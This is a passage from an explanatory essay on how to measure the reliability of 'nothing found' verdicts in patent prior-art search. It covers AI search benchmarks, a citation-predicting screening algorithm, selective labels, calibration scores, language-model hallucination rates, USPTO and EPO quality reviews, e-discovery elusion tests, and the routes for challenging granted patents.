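The high scores also depended on the contest's own search engine. Chikkamath and colleagues reran the sixth-placed team's method on a reconstruction of the test, since the office hadn't released the original. The method scored 72.70 with the contest's engine, but the same queries scored 15.03 on a different one. Queries that used only the text of the starting patent, as a real searcher would have to, scored at most 12.24 on the contest's engine.

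Better rules would have stopped the tricks, but the answer key would still have come from a single model. When Chikkamath and colleagues tested another well-regarded embedding model, it scored at most 21.07. Some of the results marked wrong may have been just as relevant as the official ones, but a contestant could only get full marks by matching the first model's results. An older benchmark called MoZIP has a similar flaw. The model being tested picks the most similar patent from a short list that search programs and patent classes helped to choose, so it never has to search.

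PatEx-Bench avoids the worst of these problems. Examiners chose the references, and the agents have no access to the answers while they work. The agents might have seen some of the answers in training, though, because US office actions are public. Knappich and colleagues searched for 100 of the benchmark's claims in a very large public collection of training text and found none. Nobody outside the companies can run this check on models with secret training data.

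### Testing agents on what examiners missed

A benchmark made from examiners' references can't show whether an agent would catch the examiners' mistakes. Hu and colleagues come closer to testing this with 80 granted patents from official validity decisions in China and the US. The agent gets the patent and has to find the prior art that the decision relied on. Whoever challenged the patent had a reason to search harder than the examiner, so this prior art is likely to include documents that the original examination missed.

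Claude Opus 5 found 55.0% of these references with Hermes, 28.7% with Claude Code and 7.7% with OpenClaw. The best result suggests that an agent could find a good part of what examiners overlook, although examiners may already have known about some of the documents, and the published decisions may have been in the models' training data.

The agents were also asked to find grounds to challenge a patent, and every case had an answer. A test of nothing-found verdicts would have to include patents for which a determined challenger had found no prior art, and require the agent to distinguish them from patents with known grounds for a challenge. The challenger's failure wouldn't prove that no prior art exists, but it is stronger evidence than one examiner's failure. The test should report separately how often the agent was right when it reported finding nothing, so that a large number of easy rejections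 couldn't hide its mistakes.

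## A screening algorithm, and the problem of calibrating verdicts

Another way to test a machine's verdicts is to see what later happens to the patents. *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?* (Zheng, 2025) judged both US examiners and an algorithm this way. Zheng estimates that, with the algorithm's help, examiners would choose patents that later patents cite 26% to 42% more often. The study had to deal with the fact that many of the outcomes that would show who was right never come to light, which is also a problem for any test of nothing-found verdicts.

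### What the algorithm predicts

Zheng's main algorithm predicts how many later patents will cite a patent in the four years after the office grants it. Economists often use this count, known as forward citations, as a measure of a patent's quality. The algorithm's inputs include:

- the number and length of the claims, and their text, which a program called Word2vec turns into 50 numbers;
- how closely those 50 numbers match the ones for earlier patents in the same technology class;
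- how many earlier patents, applications and articles the applicant cited, and how widely they are spread across technologies;
- the technology class, the group of examiners, the filing year, the size of the applicant and whether the inventor is American.

The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier trees. Zheng trained it on 199,262 patents from applications filed between 2001 and 2005, then tested it on applications filed between 2010 and 2013. The gap keeps the comparison fair because the training patents' four-year citation counts were already available when the later examiners started work. The algorithm's typical error on the later patents was 3.3 citations, compared with 6.2 for predicting each examining group's average.

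The algorithm does not search for prior art. The number of earlier patents the applicant cited accounts for 28.6% of its predictive power and the 50 numbers for 22.2%, while the two most useful similarity measures account for only 0.8% each. Another measure scores how similar an application is to the closest earlier patent, with a maximum of 1, and 80% of applications score between 0.93 and 0.98. Applications for a watering can with a float and for one without would probably get almost the same score, although the float can decide whether a claim is new.

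A heavily cited patent isn't necessarily valid. Cockburn and colleagues found that patents granted by examiners whose patents were highly cited did worse in court, and their explanation was that broad patents may attract more citations. An office that selected for predicted citations might therefore grant more influential patents without granting fewer invalid ones.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

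In machine learning, a *label* is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The 81,428 rejected applications in Zheng's training data had no label, because only granted patents have forward citations. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that lenders also face it, because they learn whether an applicant would have defaulted only if they approve the loan and the applicant accepts it.

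The cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, since somebody chose them. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), one can't calculate the average error over all cases from such data without further assumptions. People often use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but this can go wrong if the people who made the decisions knew something that isn't in the data.

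Suppose 200 applications look alike in the data. Examiners find old documents that defeat 100 of them and refuse those. The other 100 become patents and average three citations each. An algorithm trained on the patents predicts three citations for all 200 applications, so its predictions give no reason to refuse any of them. A comparison based on those predictions could count the 100 correct refusals as mistakes.

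When the AI finds no prior art, even granting the patent doesn't show whether it is valid. The office can count the patent's citations after four years, but a ruling on validity comes only if somebody challenges the patent, which few people do.

### Lenient and strict examiners

Zheng got around the missing citations with a method from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, who had compared an algorithm with bail judges. Applications reach the examiners within a group more or less at random, but some examiners grant far more of them than others. Zheng split each group into a lenient half, which granted 77.6% of applications on average, and a strict half, which granted 49.5%. With rounder numbers, the comparison works like this:

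1. Each half gets 1,000 applications. The lenient examiners grant 700 and the strict ones 500.
2. The algorithm ranks the 700 patents by predicted citations and discards the bottom 200.
3. Zheng compares the actual citations of the remaining 500 with those of the strict examiners' 500.

Examiners granted every patent in this comparison, so citation counts exist for all of them. Zheng repeated the comparison with a second algorithm, trained to predict examiners' decisions instead of citations.

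| Average citations in four years | Strict examiners alone | Lenient examiners and citation algorithm | Lenient examiners and decision algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patents | 1.79 | 2.55 (+42%) | 2.24 (+25%) |
| Patents cited at least once | 3.53 | 4.47 (+26%) | 4.15 (+17%) |

Zheng's summary gives the 26% figure, but the 42% seems more natural, because the algorithm is supposed to screen out patents that nobody cites. The averages imply that about 49% of the strict examiners' patents got no citations, compared with 43% of those that lenient examiners and the citation algorithm chose together.

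The second algorithm answers the objection that examiners aren't trying to maximise citations. It learned from examiners' earlier decisions, including refusals, and still did better than the strict examiners of 2010 to 2013. Zheng takes this as a sign that examination got worse as examiners had less time. But a model trained on many people's decisions averages out their inconsistencies, so it could beat the examiners even if examination had not got worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded from a similar exercise that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information.

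Zheng calls a patent a "false acceptance" if an examiner granted it but the algorithm would have refused it. These patents were about 5 percentage points more likely to lapse because their owners stopped paying renewal fees. This suggests that the algorithm can identify patents of little value, but it is weak evidence about validity, since an invalid patent can be worth renewing as long as nobody challenges it.

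In Zheng's count, examiners with heavier workloads made more false rejections and more false acceptances, partly because they decided more cases. But as a share of the applications they reviewed, false rejections fell and false acceptances rose. This fits Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examiners with less time grant more patents.

Zheng also estimates that public companies' annual return on assets would rise by 0.35 to 0.48 percentage points if examiners made no false acceptances. The estimate depends on the algorithm being right every time it would have refused a patent that an examiner granted.

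### What examiners know and the data leave out

Zheng's comparison doesn't require the data to include everything the examiners saw. If assignment is random, both halves get about the same number of applications with relevant prior art in some old catalogue. Whatever the lenient examiners noticed has already affected which patents they granted, and the actual citations show how good the remaining patents are.

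The result covers only extra refusals, though. The algorithm never granted an application that a lenient examiner had refused, so the study can't show how it would perform on its own. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much can be learned when the human decision-maker sees more than the record contains. In some cases, researchers can use the data only to estimate a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, they must assume, among other things, that cases which look alike in the data have similar outcomes on average, whether or not anyone observed those outcomes.

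The comparison also depends on applications being assigned to examiners close to randomly. Righi and Simcoe found that examiners specialize even within a group, and if the lenient ones happen to work in subfields where patents cite each other heavily, the comparison will make the algorithm look better than it is. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method as heuristic and proposes a more formal one, which treats the assignment of decision-makers as a natural experiment. Zheng's test data also include only applications decided before 2014. The office took about 25 months on average, so many of the slower cases from 2012 and 2013 are missing.

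I would put more weight on another difficulty.

Strict examiners refused applications across the whole range of predicted citations, including the highest, and Zheng counts this against them. But an examiner who finds prior art would also refuse applications across that range, because an idea can be likely to attract citations without being new. The office's letters to applicants would show how many of these refusals relied on a prior-art document.

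An office that adopted such an algorithm would also lose some of the evidence it needs to check the algorithm's verdicts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simplified example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. The new data contain nothing about the other type, so retraining on them can't show whether the model was wrong to refuse it.

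### Scoring stated confidence

Zheng's algorithm ranks applications, but an examiner deciding whether to rely on a nothing-found verdict needs to know how likely it is to be right. A calibrated tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of the quality of confidence figures is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a tool that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

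Suppose a tool gives 100 nothing-found verdicts, each with 90% confidence, and 30 prove wrong. Each correct verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 25, so the average is 0.25. By this measure, the tool's confidence figures are no more useful than giving 50% every time, which would also average 0.25.

If the tool had given 70% confidence to every verdict, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence, (0.9 − 0.7)². The other 0.21 remains because the tool gives every verdict the same confidence, so calibration alone wouldn't help an examiner pick out the 30 bad ones.

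### When most mistakes stay hidden

Now suppose that only 10 of the 30 mistakes ever come to light. The record shows 90 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, so the score appears to be (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09. The overconfident tool looks perfectly calibrated, and it also looks better than an honest tool that gives 70% confidence to the same verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Score if all 30 mistakes are known | Score if only 10 are known |
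|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.13 |

An office that used this record to choose between the two tools would pick the wrong one, and a developer who used it to adjust the honest tool would make that tool overconfident.

If we knew that a third of all mistakes come to light, we could infer from the 10 known mistakes that there were 30 in total. But the chance of discovery varies from case to case, which makes the correction harder. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data of this kind, in which some cases are confirmed and the rest are unknown. In one of its examples, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their finances and how severe their symptoms are.

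People are more likely to challenge a patent that costs them a lot of money. Suppose 50 of the 100 verdicts concern valuable patents and 50 concern obscure ones, with 15 mistakes in each group. Challengers expose 9 of the mistakes in the valuable group and 1 in the obscure group. The apparent error rates are then 18% and 2%, although the true rate is 30% in both. Anyone who recalibrated the tool on these results would assign 98% confidence to its verdicts on obscure patents.

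More data of the same kind won't fix this. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that biases in labels can't be detected from observational data alone, and that investigating them may take a dedicated study. Another outcome can sometimes serve as a check. Zheng used lapsed patents this way, but a lapse is better evidence of a patent's value than of its validity. The most direct way to study nothing-found verdicts would be to repeat the search for a random sample of them.

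### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Even an imperfect tool could be useful if it could flag its doubtful verdicts. In *selective prediction*, a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. This works when low confidence goes with a high chance of error. For example, an AI that reads scanned forms can send smudged ones to a person, because the smudge that causes the error is visible in the scan.

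A prior-art search tool may report high confidence that a claim is new because it never found the document that would cast doubt on it. Suppose the tool checks two claims to door closers. For the first, the search returns a modern closer that has every part of the claim except possibly one, so the tool reports low confidence and passes the case to the examiner. For the second, the claim to a "closure assembly", the search returns only jar lids. None resembles the invention, so the tool reports high confidence that the claim is new. The examiner never sees this second case, even though the search missed the old door-check patent.

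The procedure may achieve little. In an invented example, a tool reports 1,000 empty searches, and 200 of those verdicts are wrong. The tool is unsure about 200 cases in which it found a close document, and 40 of those verdicts are wrong. It is confident about the other 800, of which 160 are wrong. The examiner reviews the 200 uncertain cases and corrects all 40 mistakes, but the error rate among the remaining 800 verdicts is 20%, the same as the overall rate at the start. If the uncertain cases had contained 150 of the mistakes, the same amount of work would have cut the rate to about 6%.

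*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises a related objection. Methods for deciding when to defer to a person rely on the algorithm's assessment of its own performance. They can't be applied directly to selective labels, because nobody can check how accurate either the person or the machine is on the unlabelled cases.

A tool could flag claims using better warning signs than the documents it found: unusual vocabulary, a crowded field, or new relevant documents turning up with each rewording of the query. To estimate the probability of a miss from these signs, though, a developer would need examples of past misses, including those that rarely come to light.

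### Whether language models know what they don't know

Current language models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

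Artificial Analysis reported the rate as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates don't show how far to trust an answer once a model has given one. That also depends on how much the model knows, and it can be estimated from the firm's other scores, leaving partial answers aside:

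| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

Fable 5.2 seems to guess at least as readily as Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know the answer, but its answers are more reliable because it knows more. A model can also have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has a rate of 8%. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

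Argon's results show that a model can often recognise when its memory fails. But the test measures recall of facts, and declining to answer carries no penalty. In a patent search, "I know of no such document" is the risky answer, because the office may treat it as a reason to grant the patent. A model that has learned not to guess may invent fewer references but still report too readily that no prior art exists. Thomas Bloom used the label "open" honestly, to mean that he knew of no solution, but it still became a claim that nobody had solved the problems.

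Recent tests on search and reading tasks give reasons for caution. GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, where the firm found it more likely to omit key facts. In experiments by Knappich and colleagues, a model called far more claims new when it judged each claim in a single step than when it judged the claim part by part. A confidence figure that was accurate for one procedure might not be accurate for the other.

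The software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found 55.0% of the decisive references with one harness and 7.7% with another, though technical failures may explain some of the gap. If those figures were the chance of finding defeating prior art when it exists, and half of all claims had some, a verdict of "nothing found" would be right 69% of the time with the first harness and 52% with the second.

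## Spot checks in patent offices and in legal document review

A spot check can reveal mistaken verdicts of "nothing found" that nobody has complained about. Patent offices have checked their examiners this way for years, and their experience shows that rechecking a case correctly is harder than choosing which cases to recheck.

### Two checks at the US office

Reviewers in the US patent office's quality assurance office examine about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions a year, roughly 1% of the total. An office action passes if it meets all the legal requirements. According to GAO, the results go to Congress and the public, and managers' bonuses partly depend on them.

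In the other check, supervisors are supposed to review at least two office actions per quarter for each examiner, and the errors they find can lower the examiner's performance rating. GAO concluded in 2025 that these reviews probably make examiners look better than they are. Supervisors don't have to choose the office actions at random. One examiner told GAO that they were allowed to pick which ones the supervisor would see, and that they took care to do those well. Supervisors can also leave an error out of the rating and coach the examiner instead, which may be good management but makes the error rate less useful as a measurement.

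The way the office calculates the error rate is a bigger problem. For all but junior examiners, it divides the number of reviewed actions that contain a clear error by *all* the actions the examiner issued that year, which in effect counts the unreviewed ones as correct. The average examiner issues about 140. If the supervisor reviews eight and finds a clear error in every one, the rate is 8/140, or 5.7%, and the examiner passes because the limit is 6.49%. An average examiner would need errors in ten reviewed actions to fail, and fewer than 20% of examiners get ten reviews in a year.

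The quality assurance office's random sample is much better evidence, but its headline figures are easy to misread. In fiscal year 2023, between 92% and 98% of the work complied with each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% complied with all four. For example, if 8 out of 100 office actions break one requirement, 2 break another, 3 break each of the remaining two, and none breaks more than one, then 16 are faulty even though compliance with each requirement is at least 92%. The patent office set goals for the separate requirements but none for the combined figure.

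The sample behind the 84% mixes rejections with allowances, so even that figure isn't an accuracy rate for verdicts that nothing was found. Under the standard in USPTO's *Quality metrics*, an examiner can fail by making an unjustified rejection or by omitting a needed one. A reviewer can often spot an unjustified rejection by reading the cited document, but may need a document the examiner never found to spot an omitted one.

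### Whether reviewers search again

Reviewers have little time to look for such documents. The MITRE Corporation, an independent firm, evaluated the process for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Has Opportunities to Improve its Patent Examination Process* (2021). Examiners spent about 20 hours on an application, including 8 on searching, while reviewers had 4 hours for the whole review. MITRE warned that reviewers might therefore not notice when an examiner had missed relevant prior art and allowed a claim.

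USPTO's documents suggest that reviewers search for prior art in some reviews and only read the file in others. Its examination manual, in the section *Quality Review Program for Examined Patent Applications*, says that reviewers independently search for only a subsample of the allowed applications they review. The *Statutory Compliance Master Review Form* (2024) has a yes-or-no question on whether the reviewer searched. If the reviewer thinks a claim should have been rejected over prior art, the form also records whether the prior-art document came from the reviewer's own search or was already on the examiner's or applicant's list.

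Reading the file can still catch important mistakes. A careful reader could notice that the examiner had overlooked the cork bob if the seed merchant's catalogue was on the applicant's list, but would have no reason to suspect a mistake if nobody had found the catalogue. The form also has questions about the examiner's search, such as whether the examiner adjusted it after the applicant amended the claims. Like a log of queries, the answers can do little more than expose a careless search.

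The office could use the completed forms to publish separate error rates for reviews with and without a search. If the office chose at random which reviews included a search, a much higher error rate in those reviews would suggest that the others were missing many errors. The compliance rates in GAO's report combine the two kinds of review.

### Passing reviews get less scrutiny

If a reviewer reports an error, the reviewer's supervisor, the examiner's supervisor and a quality specialist all look at it, and the examiner's department can dispute it. Nobody has to check a review that reports no errors. *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent … Quality Review Program* (2025), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, found that about 82% of the reviews from fiscal years 2021 to 2023 reported no errors. The quality assurance office couldn't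 show that supervisors had rechecked any of them.

The office had a procedure for auditing reviewers whose rate of reported errors was more than three standard deviations above or below the average. It could never select an unusually lenient reviewer, because the lower limit was below zero and even a reviewer who reported no errors would have been above it. One reviewer reported obviousness errors in 3 of 231 office actions, when the average rate of about 11% would have produced about 25. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, though the reviewer may have received better work than most.

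Later corrections also favoured the office. GAO found that managers had changed the outcomes of 41 completed reviews between fiscal year 2021 and May 2024, 39 of them from fail to pass. Office policy let managers withdraw a reported error at this stage but generally not add a new one. These changes barely affect a rate based on about 12,000 reviews a year. The missing checks on passing reviews matter far more, because nobody knows how many of those reviews should have been fails.

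Errors that reviewers find don't always get fixed. The inspector general's auditors took a random sample of 65 errors in continuing applications, which build on the same applicant's earlier ones, and found that supervisors hadn't corrected 23 of the errors. In 10 cases the office had issued a patent although a reviewer had reported that the examiner should have made a rejection.

The USPTO accepted the recommendations in both reports. From fiscal year 2026, it is also directing extra reviews to areas where its statistics show unusual deviations. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can't replace random sampling. Targeted reviews of applications with many related filings had already found errors in almost 39% of allowances, but that rate can't be used to estimate errors in ordinary applications. And if every examiner in a field misses the same old catalogues, the field's statistics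 won't look unusual.

### Three examiners and an auditor

The European Patent Office (EPO) checks more of its work before sending it out. The EPO says three technically qualified examiners sign off every search report and every proposed grant. Since November 2023 it has also encouraged the first examiner to consult the other two before or during the search. This is more useful than a check at the end, because a colleague who knows the term "door check" can suggest it before the search begins but may not think of it when reading a finished report full of results about jar lids.

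The office says the other two examiners discuss and review the search, but doesn't say that they repeat it. How much they add therefore depends on how much time they have, and with too little they could sign after only a quick reading. *Concerns about deteriorating patent quality at the EPO* (Kluwer Patent Blog, 2023), published some months before the change, includes a list of demands, among them enough hours for a comprehensive search and enough time for the three examiners to discuss every application.

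A separate audit unit then checks a random sample. According to slides by the EPO (2024), the auditors draw this sample from files finished the previous business day, after a manager has approved them. Auditors who disagree with the examiners contact them, and the examiners can still correct a mistake before the applicant sees it. To help the auditors, the examiners summarise what they searched for, where and how. The office keeps this summary confidential, according to the EPO's *Search summary*, so outsiders can't use it to judge a search.

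In its quality report for 2025, the EPO says auditors found a closer prior-art document in only 2.8% of audited searches. Chambers' *Published indicators* reports that an earlier audit found one in 4% of 802 searches. The 2.8% is encouraging, but it is an average over all searches, and in most of them the examiner had already found something that counted against a claim. Only 16.2% of the office's searches in 2025 found nothing but background documents, the result closest to a nothing-found verdict.

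The published figures don't show how many of the auditors' discoveries concerned nothing-found searches. The rate for those searches would be 2.8% if the discoveries were spread evenly across all searches, and 17% (2.8/16.2) if they all concerned nothing-found searches. The EPO could settle this by publishing the breakdown, though the numbers would be small. A sample of 800 would contain about 130 nothing-found searches, and if auditors found closer documents in 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 14%.

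The auditors may miss documents too. Their most common finding was that the examiner's opinion contained an overly strict objection. They reported this in 8.5% of files, three times as often as a missed document. Examiners may actually make that mistake more often, but it is also easier for an auditor to see.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose checkers examine 300 randomly chosen nothing-found verdicts and find no errors. That doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rates above 1% would make a clean sample even less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In general:

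upper limit after *n* checks without an error ≈ 3 / *n*

The limit is 3% after 100 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000. But this assumes that the checkers recognise every error in the sample. If they catch only a share *c* of the errors, then:

reported error rate = true error rate × *c*

If 20% of verdicts are wrong and the checkers catch 40% of the errors, they will report an error rate of 8%. Missed errors also raise the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample, to 3 / (*c* × *n*), where *c* is the share of errors the checkers catch and *n* is the number of verdicts they check. If *c* is 40% and the checkers find no errors in 300 verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

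A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. If 12,000 checks produce an error rate of 8%, the margin of error from sampling is only about half a percentage point. The uncertainty about *c* is far more important:

| Share of errors that checkers catch | True error rate if they report 8% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% |

An office that publishes the 8% without an estimate of *c* has told the public very little about how many verdicts are wrong.

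### Sampling what the software threw away

Lawyers face a similar problem but have a better way to check. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Software ranks the emails by likely relevance, and lawyers read those near the top and leave the rest unread. To estimate how many relevant emails they missed, they read a random sample of the unread ones. They call this an *elusion test*.

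Suppose the lawyers have found 7,500 relevant documents and the software has discarded 500,000. They read 2,400 of the discards and find 12 relevant ones, or 0.5%. The calculation has three steps:

1. The pile contains about 0.5% × 500,000 = 2,500 relevant documents.
2. The total number of relevant documents is about 7,500 + 2,500 = 10,000.
3. Recall is about 7,500 / 10,000 = 75%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 documents. The 95% range runs from about 1,300 to 4,400 missed documents, which puts recall between 63% and 85%. The 0.5% elusion rate can also mislead on its own, because the same rate would mean a recall of 17% if the lawyers had found only 500 relevant documents.

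The test works because a lawyer who opens a discarded email can usually see whether it is relevant, so *c* is high. The lawyers' judgment needn't be perfect. If they recognised only 80% of the relevant emails in the sample, the 12 they found would imply a total of 15 in the sample, and the estimated recall would fall to 71%.

In 2018, a federal court in Illinois adopted a detailed spot-check protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. A party that used software to exclude documents had to draw a sample of 3,000: 500 that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded and nobody had read. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Someone who knows that a document was discarded may expect it to be irrelevant.

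The order described a recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as decisive. The other side could also see any relevant, unprivileged documents found in the sample and argue that they were important. A review that misses a quarter of the relevant documents may be good enough if the missing ones repeat information in the others, but not if one of them is the email in which two companies agree on a price.

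### When to stop reading

Newer software learns from each document the lawyers read and reorders the rest, so somebody has to decide when to stop. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) describes a simple rule. The lawyers first read random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. They set these aside, run the search without using them, and stop once it has found all ten again. If the search had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Finding all ten is therefore strong evidence that the search has found more than 70% of the relevant documents.

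The rule tends to make lawyers read too much. The last of ten randomly chosen relevant documents turns up, on average, when the search has found 10/11, or 91%, of all the relevant ones. A party that needs only 70% recall therefore pays for extra reading. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) developed rules that allow larger samples. They showed that reading more random documents at the start usually lowers the total cost because the search overshoots its target by less.

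Language models can read every document instead of only ranking them. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on the screening of medical papers. Their system found 96.7% of the papers that belonged in a review, compared with 81.7% for the usual method of two human screeners. If that result carries over to lawsuits, discard piles will contain fewer relevant documents. Lawyers can still check those piles with an elusion test, because the test doesn't depend on how the software made its choices. But the test needs a judge other than the model that sorted the documents, since that model would probably repeat its mistakes.

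### Why this doesn't work for patents

An examiner could also take a random sample of the documents that a search didn't return. Suppose 100 million documents are left and three of them would each defeat the claim. A sample of 10,000 has about a 0.03% chance of including even one:

10,000 × 3 / 100,000,000 = 0.0003

The examiner would almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the three documents existed. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no decisive documents in a sample of 10,000 means that at most about 0.03% of the pile is decisive, which could still be 30,000 documents. The examiner would have to read about 63 million documents to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the three.

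The lawyers' stopping rule fails in patent search for the same reason. It starts with a random sample containing ten relevant documents, and an examiner would have to read tens of millions of documents to find one relevant document. Lawyers can also accept a recall of 75%, whereas a single document in the missing 25% can invalidate a patent claim.

Sampling where mistakes are more likely would help a little. In the earlier example, where the examiner stopped after 50 results, a checker who read the next 500 would find the door-check patent at number 400, but would miss it if it were millions of places down.

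Sampling *verdicts* remains practical. If 20% of "nothing found" verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 60 mistakes. The checkers then need a good way to recognise these mistakes and an estimate of how many they miss.

### Tests with known answers

The office can estimate *c* by giving checkers cases whose answers are known. It takes claims that a particular document is known to defeat, removes that document from the file, and mixes these cases with ordinary ones without telling the checkers which are which. The document stays in the databases, so the checkers can still find it by searching.

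Suppose the office plants 200 such cases and the checkers find the decisive document, or an equally good one, in 80. Then *c* is about 40%, with a 95% range of 33% to 47%. If the same checkers report an 8% error rate on ordinary verdicts, the true rate is about 20%, and probably between 17% and 24%. The office could test an AI search tool the same way and repeat the test after each update with little effort.

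Like a benchmark built from examiners' references, this test leaves out documents that nobody has found, so it probably overstates the share of errors that checkers catch. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, with half the errors coming from documents like the planted ones and half from documents that are much harder to find. If checkers catch 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second, they report an error rate of 4% + 1% = 5%. Dividing that by the test's 40% catch rate gives an estimate of 12.5%, well below the true 20%.

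The office could make some test cases harder by rewriting a claim in unusual words, such as "pivotable barrier member" for "door". This would show whether checkers can recognize a claim disguised in ways the office has thought of. The office would also have to keep the cases realistic and the answers hidden. An experienced checker may notice an old application in this week's work, and an AI tool could look up the public file or may have been trained on it.

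### Searching twice

The most direct check is to have someone repeat the whole search without seeing the first result. In 2021, MITRE recommended a similar check, in which two examiners would work in parallel on the same randomly selected applications. It noted that the patent office didn't know how often two examiners would reach the same outcome on the same application. The office agreed with the recommendation.

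Full searches take longer than ordinary reviews, but the office wouldn't necessarily need more staff. Its 12,000 reviews a year, at four hours each, take 48,000 hours. The same hours would pay for 2,400 complete examinations of 20 hours. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, that short reviews catch 40% of the errors, and that full examinations catch 70%:

| | Checks | Reported error rate | Margin of error from sampling |
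|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 12,000 | 8% | ±0.5 points |
| Full examinations | 2,400 | 14% | ±1.4 points |

The smaller sample gives a less precise estimate, but one much closer to the truth. The office would lose some detail, because with 2,400 cases spread evenly over its nine technology centers, the margin of error for each center would be about ±4 points. It could still use short reviews for mistakes that a reader can see, such as an unjustified rejection, and do full searches only for allowances.

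As with the two-search estimate, the result is misleading if both searches tend to miss the same documents, so the second examiner should use different tools and, if possible, have a different background.

Planted cases can show how well the second search works. If the second examiners find 70% of the planted documents and find new defeating prior art for 14% of the allowed claims, the estimated error rate is 20% (14% divided by 0.7). The real rate is probably higher, because the documents that both examiners missed are likely to be harder to find than the planted ones.

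## Appeals and challenges to granted patents

Spot checks cost the patent office money, and the people who carry them out gain little by finding a missed document. A company facing a demand for $20 million has a much stronger motive to find one. It can pay for months of searching, including in old trade catalogues that no examiner had time to open. But it first has to learn that the patent exists, and then find a procedure that lets it submit the evidence.

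### Five ways to reopen a verdict

The costs and durations below are approximate, and the US fees are those for large companies.

| Route | Who can start it | Cost | Duration | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the US office's board | An applicant whose claims the examiner has rejected twice | $3,400 in fees, plus a lawyer | 7 months at the board | The office has to justify the rejection |
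| Third-party submission before a US grant | Anyone | Free for up to three documents | No separate proceeding | Nobody; the examiner decides what the documents are worth |
| US inter partes review | Anyone except the owner | $52,000 in fees, plus several hundred thousand for lawyers and experts | 18 months | The challenger, by showing that a claim is more likely than not invalid |
| European opposition | Anyone, within nine months of the grant | €900 in fees, plus a lawyer | 2 years | The opponent, usually to a similar standard |
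| US court | Mostly companies that the owner has sued or threatened | Often millions | 2 years or more | The challenger, by "clear and convincing evidence" |

None of these procedures normally includes a new search by the office or the court. In an applicant's appeal, the judges decide whether the examiner's rejection was justified. In the other procedures, outsiders have to find the documents themselves. A court can consider both the seed merchant's catalogue and an old watering can that nobody described in print, but an inter partes review can consider only the catalogue, because it is limited to patents and printed publications.

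The burden of proof matters when the evidence is old or incomplete. An undated catalogue that was probably printed before the application may be sufficient evidence in an inter partes review but not in court.

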